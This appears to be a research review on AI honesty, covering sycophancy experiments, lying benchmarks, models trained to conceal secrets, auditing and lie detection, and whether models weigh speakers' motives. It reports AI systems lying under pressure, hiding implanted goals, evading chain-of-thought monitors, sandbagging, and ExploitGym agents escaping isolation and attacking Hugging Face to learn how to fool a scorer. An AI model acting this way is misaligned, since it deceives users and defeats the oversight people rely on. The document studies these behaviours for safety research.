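Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the following differences between people who received flattering and unflattering responses:

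| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The scale for moral trust asked, among other things, whether the chatbot was truthful and genuine and had integrity. Flattery therefore improved people's opinion of the chatbot's honesty, which they should have doubted. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and these descriptions were about as common among those who used the unflattering one.

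In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants read the same replies but believed they came from either a human or an AI system, and flattery influenced both groups about equally. People might wonder what a person who praised everything wanted and perhaps see no such motive in a chatbot, but this result gives little support to the idea that they are especially trusting of machines. Flattery had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective. That could mean that an apparent lack of motive makes flattery more effective, or that people consider an adviser objective because it agrees with them.

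The live experiment also used a rather harsh comparison, since the researchers told the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have trusted this chatbot less because it was hostile, so the differences in the table don't show how flattery compares with a neutral answer.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" persona and two flattering personas. Participants rated the objective persona lower on respect than the others. It also seemed more likely than the ordinary chatbot to make people less confident in their opinions, although the overall evidence for effects on confidence was uncertain. People may therefore think less of an honest chatbot for disagreeing with them, even when the alternative is not outright flattery.

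But people don't always prefer more flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate responses to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They recognised the stronger flattery, and rated neutral or supportive responses higher in quality than critical or sycophantic ones. In most conditions, the most flattering responses also seemed less warm. This is compatible with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared flattery with criticism. Moderate flattery may be harder to notice than extreme flattery, and so more likely to earn people's trust.

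### Warning people about flattery

If people trust flattering chatbots because they don't think about why a chatbot would agree with them, a warning should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who each talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

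The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it slightly less objective (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18). The warnings did not reliably weaken people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were in the right were below 0.10, but the margins of error reached about 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible.

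People can therefore be influenced by a speaker they do not trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery from other people continued to affect listeners who recognised it as insincere. They also found that the warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may influence people through those feelings. Alternatively, people may have believed the warning but thought it applied to others.

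Disclosure worked better in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy experiment, perhaps because it revealed the chatbot's goal, while the warnings about flattery described a tendency without giving a reason for it. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about policy than a judgment that they behaved well. An experiment could test whether knowing the reason helps by explaining to people how training rewards agreement.

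### Honesty under pressure

Researchers must establish what a model believes before they can call its false answer a lie. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

The MASK benchmark contains more than 1,500 examples. In each, researchers ask a model about a fact in neutral terms, several times and sometimes indirectly. They also give it a separate prompt in which the truth conflicts with some other objective. Suppose a model, when asked plainly, says the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, but then writes a press statement putting it below 5%. MASK would count the statement as a lie. It would not count a response as a lie if the model avoided answering or had no consistent belief about the fact.

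Among ten prominent models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more factually accurate but to lie more often, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The ten models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

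These rates are hard to compare with the roughly 60% of people who lied in the studies by Levine, Kim and Hamel when the truth was a problem. The two sets of situations have little in common, and Ren and colleagues designed their prompts to produce lies. They also built the intention to mislead into the examples instead of testing for it separately.

In the MASK benchmark, the pressure on a model to lie often comes from someone else's motive. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories. In one, the system prompt (instructions that a company can give a chatbot out of the user's sight) tells the model certain facts but encourages it to tell the user a different story. Other examples include requests to invent statistics, spread misinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A user who asked what the chatbot itself had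 to gain would miss the reason for the lie, which is the motive of the person or company giving the instructions.

MASK treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, so a model that gave the same false answer with or without pressure would count as mistaken but honest. MASK is therefore suited to finding lies that appear when there is a reason to lie, but it could miss a falsehood that a model had learned to repeat in every situation.

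### Models that conceal a goal

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to act on a secret while denying that they know it. One, for example, always treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues built a similar model. When a user asked it to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used feminine forms. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information. Its written reasoning showed that it was treating the user as female and meant to deny it.

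Nobody gains from this secret, so a user who looked for a motive would find no reason to doubt the denial. The translation reveals the secret because it conflicts with the model's description of itself. Levine recommends this kind of comparison for human speakers too, but it works only if a user happens to ask for something that exposes the secret.

Auditors can ask a model much more than an ordinary user can. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic audited a model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation or excessive deference to users, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

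When the investigator could only chat with the model, it included the right behaviour among its guesses in 35.5% of runs. Its success depended heavily on whether the behaviour showed up in ordinary conversation. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. Sycophancy is hard to detect this way because a single agreeable answer looks much like any other polite reply.

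Other tools helped more than direct questions. The best one used a second model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text outside the chat format. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs. A technique from the study by Marks and colleagues makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal something it has learned to hide as an assistant. When this technique was combined with a second model in the same way, the investigator succeeded in 53.2% of runs. However, adjusting the models' internal activity to try to make them more honest reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

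These results came from one investigator and from behaviours the researchers had implanted. A stronger investigator might do better, and a naturally acquired goal might be harder to find. The investigator also knew there was something to look for, while a user who sees no motive may never start looking.

Lie detectors that examine a model's internal activity could in principle remove the need to guess at its motives. Cooney and colleagues tested two such detectors and one based on the probabilities of the model's answers. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on truths, so guessing scores 0.50. When prompts told the models to lie, the three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. With 13 models that had learned to lie through training, the detectors' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the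 models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs.

Asking a model afterwards is sometimes enough to detect a lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that conceal information because of censorship, and found that asking a model to classify its own response was a strong way to detect lies. Ren and colleagues report that models that lied under pressure often admitted it afterwards. Asking is less useful with models that have learned to deny their secrets, like those in *AuditBench*.

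### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR investigated why.

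METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in understanding how the automated scorer worked than in stealing the answers, the more obvious motive. Many of their tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and within hours of setting up their message board the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and would disqualify them for cheating. They hoped records at Hugging Face would show them how to deceive the scorer.

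The agents' behaviour fits this explanation better than the obvious one, that they simply wanted answers. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, because they thought having seen it would count against them.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared. An outsider who knew how the scoring worked would therefore have concluded that the agents had no reason to attack anyone. Working out a speaker's motive requires knowing what the speaker believes it can gain, and that belief may be false.

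METR's investigators already knew what the agents had done and inferred a motive from it, whereas someone who judges honesty by motive starts with the motive and infers whether the speaker is honest. The investigators used more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. An ordinary user has no such records when deciding whether to believe an answer.

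Even these records left room for doubt. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that these AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an agent's malicious contribution to a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the contribution's harmless-sounding description was deceptive. METR noticed no lies by the AI analysts but could not rule them out. People who use one AI system to discover another's motives also have to decide whether to trust the first.

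### When written reasoning reveals less

METR and the best-performing detector in the study by Cooney and colleagues both relied on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reading this reasoning is the closest thing to seeing a speaker weigh whether to lie, but it is useful only if the model writes down the considerations that matter.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage.

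OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers the model better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for more serious misbehaviour.

A model that misbehaves less often has less to reveal, but OpenAI's tests measure how much its reasoning reveals when it does misbehave. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the definition in OpenAI's system card, which describes a decrease in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains about the model's own misbehaviour. A chain of thought from Astra that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than one from Sol would be, if both models were equally likely to misbehave.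 Astra's better behaviour may compensate for this, but relying on that means trusting the model's general record rather than what its reasoning shows about a particular answer.

### Is "motive" the right word?

One objection is that AI systems may not have motives. A car seller may lie to earn a commission, but a model may produce a false statement only because training linked certain questions to certain answers. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to say the sky is green. The model would not be lying if it had come to believe this, or if it had acquired what they call a "conditioned reflex", with no internal sense that the statement is false. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had used to study concealment and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that their statements supposedly contradicted.

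If the objection is right, asking what a chatbot wants could mislead users. They may suspect deception when the chatbot has made a simple error, or trust a sycophantic answer because they can't think of anything the chatbot would gain. Users would do better to ask what its training rewarded and what it has been instructed to do.

People can use goals to predict what a system will do without settling whether it has wants or feelings. Ren and colleagues similarly define belief by consistent answers, while accepting that people disagree about whether models believe anything in the human sense. The agents in the ExploitGym tests acted as if they wanted to satisfy the scorer, and that goal makes sense of the attack, the interest in scoring records and the warnings to newcomers. Without it, each would have to be explained as a separate reflex. However, METR identified this goal after the fact,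 and it is easier to fit a goal to past behaviour than to predict something new.

Predictions about unfamiliar situations are a better test. Cooney and colleagues checked whether their models still assumed the user's gender in tasks unlike those they had trained on. A belief that guides behaviour generally should persist in such tasks, unlike a reflex tied to particular questions. Their models passed this test substantially more often than earlier ones, so attributing a hidden belief to them is more than a figure of speech. The same evidence suggests that attributing one to many earlier models was not justified.

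How much an AI system's motives matter depends on what someone wants to know. Cooney and colleagues point out that an auditor trying to prevent harm may only need to detect bad behaviour, whatever the model believes. But they also argue that one harmful act could be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence of a harmful goal behind it would be a stronger reason to expect more. Rather than work out a chatbot's motives, a car buyer who asked it about a gearbox can more simply ask again in a new conversation, without praising the car, and see whether the answer changes.

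## Can language models judge speakers by their motives?

People increasingly use language models to read advertisements, reviews and advice for them, so it matters whether models take the writer's motives into account. For example, a chatbot may answer a question about a car using the dealer's own website. The buyer then depends on the chatbot to allow for the dealer's wish to sell the car. If it repeats the sales pitch as fact, it can mislead the buyer even without any hidden goal of its own.

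Researchers can also use language models to test whether weighing a speaker's motives requires a human mind. If a system trained mainly on text can do it, the ability can't depend on mental mechanisms that only people have.

### Advice, spied answers and bonuses

Wu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Watson and Morgan's circle-counting game, with the same model in both roles. A two-second limit doesn't make the task harder for a model, so the researchers added noise to the pictures instead. The models' first guesses were right 18% to 44% of the time, less often than people's.

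Like people, both models moved less towards advice than towards a spied answer. They also moved further when the players' interests matched than when the players were competing, a larger difference than people showed. When the models reasoned in writing first, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, much further than people did. Wu and colleagues worry that written reasoning makes models too trusting, but people would probably have done better by moving further too.

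The second experiment used the credit card, house and medicine recommendations from research by Oktar and colleagues. Each language model rated the recommended option for 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. In separate conversations, it also rated how trustworthy each adviser was and how good each incentive was for the adviser. The researchers entered these adviser and incentive ratings into the rational model of vigilance and checked whether it predicted the language model's ratings of the options. They also compared the language model's ratings of the options with people's.

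| Language model | Type | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Standard | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.326 | 0.643 |
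| Llama 3.1-8B | Small | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Small | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Small | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The large standard models agreed closely with people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when someone recommended a product to it directly, but −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, as a shopping assistant would. Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

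A high correlation shows that the models' ratings rise and fall with people's, but not that the models trust speakers as much as people do. A model that rated every card two points higher than people did would still have a correlation of 1 with their ratings. The models also judged all 16 combinations in one conversation, which made the differences in incentive easy to notice.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the computations behind vigilance are not unique to human cognition. The results support this if vigilance means adjusting trust to incentives and benevolence. They don't show that models and people make this adjustment in the same way, since a model could have learned from human writing that people distrust strangers with large bonuses.

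### Sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues collected 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos for products such as internet security services and nutritional supplements. They removed the brand names so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the quality of each product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was.

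The correlation with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, depending on the language model and the prompt. The researchers then added a sentence telling the language models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. The correlation rose for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly for eight of them. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.18, and the highest was 0.31. Even with the extra sentence, the rational model typically explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

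Distraction seems to be part of the difficulty. In most conditions, the models' ratings fitted the rational model better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. A long pitch contains jokes, anecdotes and product details, which may lead the models to give less weight to the channel's interest in the sale.

The models may also have done better than the low correlations suggest. The bonus varied widely in the credit card scenario, but every YouTube channel had a sponsor, and viewers rarely learn how much a sponsor pays. If the incentives were similar, they could explain little of the variation in the ratings. It may also have been reasonable to rely on the product details, as readers of Ms. K.'s fullest account relied on its content. Wu and colleagues had no human ratings of the videos, so people might have done no better.

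*Beyond Skepticism*, a later paper written by Minghao Chen and colleagues in July 2026, claims a larger improvement from prompts. It is unrelated to the consumer research of the same name. The paper asked models to judge tutors who recommended translations, and prompted the models to reason about a teacher's aims and incentives. Chen and colleagues report that the models' judgments correlated at 0.958 with human judgments, and at 0.29 to 0.35 with a rational model on recordings of real lessons.

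These results need independent confirmation. The paper gives 30 correlations for the ten models without the new prompts, and all 30 match those of Wu and colleagues to the third decimal place. Another 16 match in the test with real lessons. Different tasks would not produce identical numbers, so the comparison between the new prompts and the old ones is unreliable. The paper therefore can't count as a second demonstration that models weigh motives.

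### Bad advice in a puzzle game

Models that act on a user's behalf must also decide whether to follow advice. *Under the Influence*, from February 2026, tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into a corner can get stuck and make the puzzle impossible to solve.

One model tried to solve a puzzle while another, which had the solution, gave it advice. The researchers told the adviser either to help the player or to make it fail. They normally told the player only that the advice might or might not be useful. In a third condition, the adviser again tried to mislead the player, but the researchers warned the player that this might happen. Five models served in both roles, on ten puzzles. All five now have newer successors.

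The researchers gave players one point for solving a puzzle thanks to good advice or despite bad advice, and subtracted one for failing because of bad advice or despite good advice. They left out cases where the advice could not have made a difference. The vigilance score is the average of these points and ranges from −1 to 1.

| Player | Puzzles solved without advice | Vigilance without a warning | Vigilance with a warning |
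|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

GPT-5's score of 0.76 means it solved 88% of the puzzles despite misleading advice and failed 12%. Grok 4 Fast did almost as well as GPT-5 when playing alone, but solved only about a quarter of the puzzles when the advice was misleading. So a model that could solve a puzzle alone wouldn't necessarily reject a bad plan for it.

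The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most. It did about as well with a suspect adviser as it had alone, which suggests that it could tell good moves from bad ones but had not checked the advice until it was warned. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Grok 4 Fast improved but still failed many puzzles it could solve alone.

In truth-default theory, the warning would count as a trigger from a third party. The players never learned what the adviser stood to gain, so the experiment tests how models respond to a possible intention to mislead, not whether they would infer that intention from an incentive. Some advisers were also better at misleading than others. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave good advice despite its instructions, so a player could score well against it without being suspicious.

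Models usually wrote less reasoning with helpful advice than when they played alone. They wrote more when they overcame misleading advice. When misleading advice made them fail a puzzle they could otherwise solve, they generally wrote less. They may have accepted the plan and stopped working on the problem, or they may have followed it for some other reason and needed little reasoning to do so.

### Do models overlook malice?

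A listener must think of a motive before doubting someone because of it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examines which motives models attribute to a whistleblower. In the main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is charging an insurer for treatment he never gave. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

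Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model, and four recent Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) rated how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague. Wu and Shi compared the models' ratings with those of 867 people from earlier research. When the doctor reported the fraud, all five models rated self-interest and the wish to harm lower than people did. On a six-point scale, the Claude models' ratings were 0.10 to 1.46 points lower for self-interest and 0.08 to 1.71 lower for harm.

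The difference between people and Gemma was clearer when nobody suggested a motive. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 201 people had explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on what he did, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share of Gemma's answers mentioning such a wish rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, the share was 7% or less.

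Gemma might have detected the possible malice without mentioning it in its answers, because its developers could have trained it to avoid accusing people. To check this, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. They put the probe's reading and the model's rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing motive.

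For a doctor who reported the fraud to the clinic, the wish to harm scored 0.10 on a probe inside Gemma and −0.02 in the model's ratings, a difference well within the margin of error. The ratings therefore didn't seem to leave out a suspicion represented inside the model. Duty, however, scored 0.69 on the probe and 1.18 in the ratings, so the ratings attributed more virtue to the doctor than the model appeared to represent internally. A probe can miss information that the model stores in another form. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on the Claude models.

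The study tests judgments about why someone acted, not whether that person is telling the truth. Still, a whistleblower's report is an accusation, like Ms. K.'s, and a listener who doesn't consider a possible grudge has one less reason to question it. The human answers are also a questionable standard, because the whistleblowers are fictional, so nobody can check their motives, and people tend to overestimate self-interest in others. A model that infers less self-interest than people do could be more accurate about whistleblowers in general.

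### Do models believe too much?

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) gave people and language models the standard task from deception research and collected nearly 1,000 judgments. People called 59% to 64% of the statements true, depending on the prompt, and models called 67% to 99% true. When nobody asked GPT-4 about honesty, it did not raise the possibility of deception, as Levine expects of people in the truth-default.

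*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) extended the comparison to eight models and 4,800 judgments. Reasoning models had a weaker truth bias than the other models, but a stronger one than people. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were worse at taking motives into account, because a model can rate all speakers as less honest without getting better at identifying which ones to doubt.

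Three of the models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1) judged truths well and lies poorly, which the researchers describe as a sycophantic tendency. However, a truth bias alone produces the same pattern. An experiment could separate the two by varying whether the user seems to believe the statement. Sycophancy should make the model agree with the user in both cases, while a truth bias should make it call the statement true whatever the user seems to believe.

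Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found that a model can also lean the other way. In 12 studies, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, judge recordings of people while playing various human judges. Higley (2025) reports more than 19,000 of these simulated judges in the university's announcement, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* Because they all ran on one model, they are much weaker evidence than 19,000 people would be.

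In one study, the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 53% of the time and call 83% of all statements lies. In a setting where 90% of statements are honest, its accuracy would be:

0.9 × 19.5% + 0.1 × 85.8% = 26.1%

Markowitz and Levine found that the model was less accurate than people overall and more inclined to judge that speakers were lying, though its accuracy in short interrogations was similar to people's. It did best when people described their feelings about friends. It scored 57.7% on those statements, and the average human judge would score 59.6%. It also tended to believe those statements, as people do.

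### Is this a human default of belief?

Some of these failures look like the human truth-default: the models could take a dishonest or hostile motive into account, but did so mainly when something pointed to it. GPT-4 did not mention deception until asked about it, Gemma rarely mentioned malice until the story included a grudge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted bad advice much better after a warning.

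A general default of belief can't explain the other results. Gemini 1.5 Flash called most statements lies in interrogations but leaned towards belief in chats about friends. That fits Street's account better, since the model may have expected more lies in an interrogation. But in Street's account judges use context sensibly, and this model doubted four out of five truthful speakers in the interrogations. Grok 4 Fast failed differently, by continuing to follow bad plans after a warning that should have ended any passive belief.

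Training may be another cause. Wu and colleagues point out that developers reward models for following instructions and satisfying users, and much less for questioning a source. A model trained this way might treat a sales pitch or a bad plan as something to act on. Levine gives a different cause for the human default.

The only direct test of this explanation concerns malice, and it gives the explanation little support. Wu and Shi also examined Gemma 4 12B as it was before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Its internal signal for a wish to harm was no stronger than in the finished model, so the later training doesn't seem to have removed an earlier suspicion. Only two layers of the earlier model gave usable readings, and the result may not apply to sales pitches. The model could also have learned its charitable assumptions from its original training text, where writers may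 seldom mention spite unless it matters to the story.

Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking a model to choose among several used cars from their sellers' descriptions, with a passing mention that one seller earns a large commission. Some prompts would tell the model to consider motives, and others would not. If the commission affected the choice only when the prompt mentioned motives, the model would be failing to take the motive into account without being told to. If the commission never affected the choice, the model would be failing to use the motive even when told to consider it.
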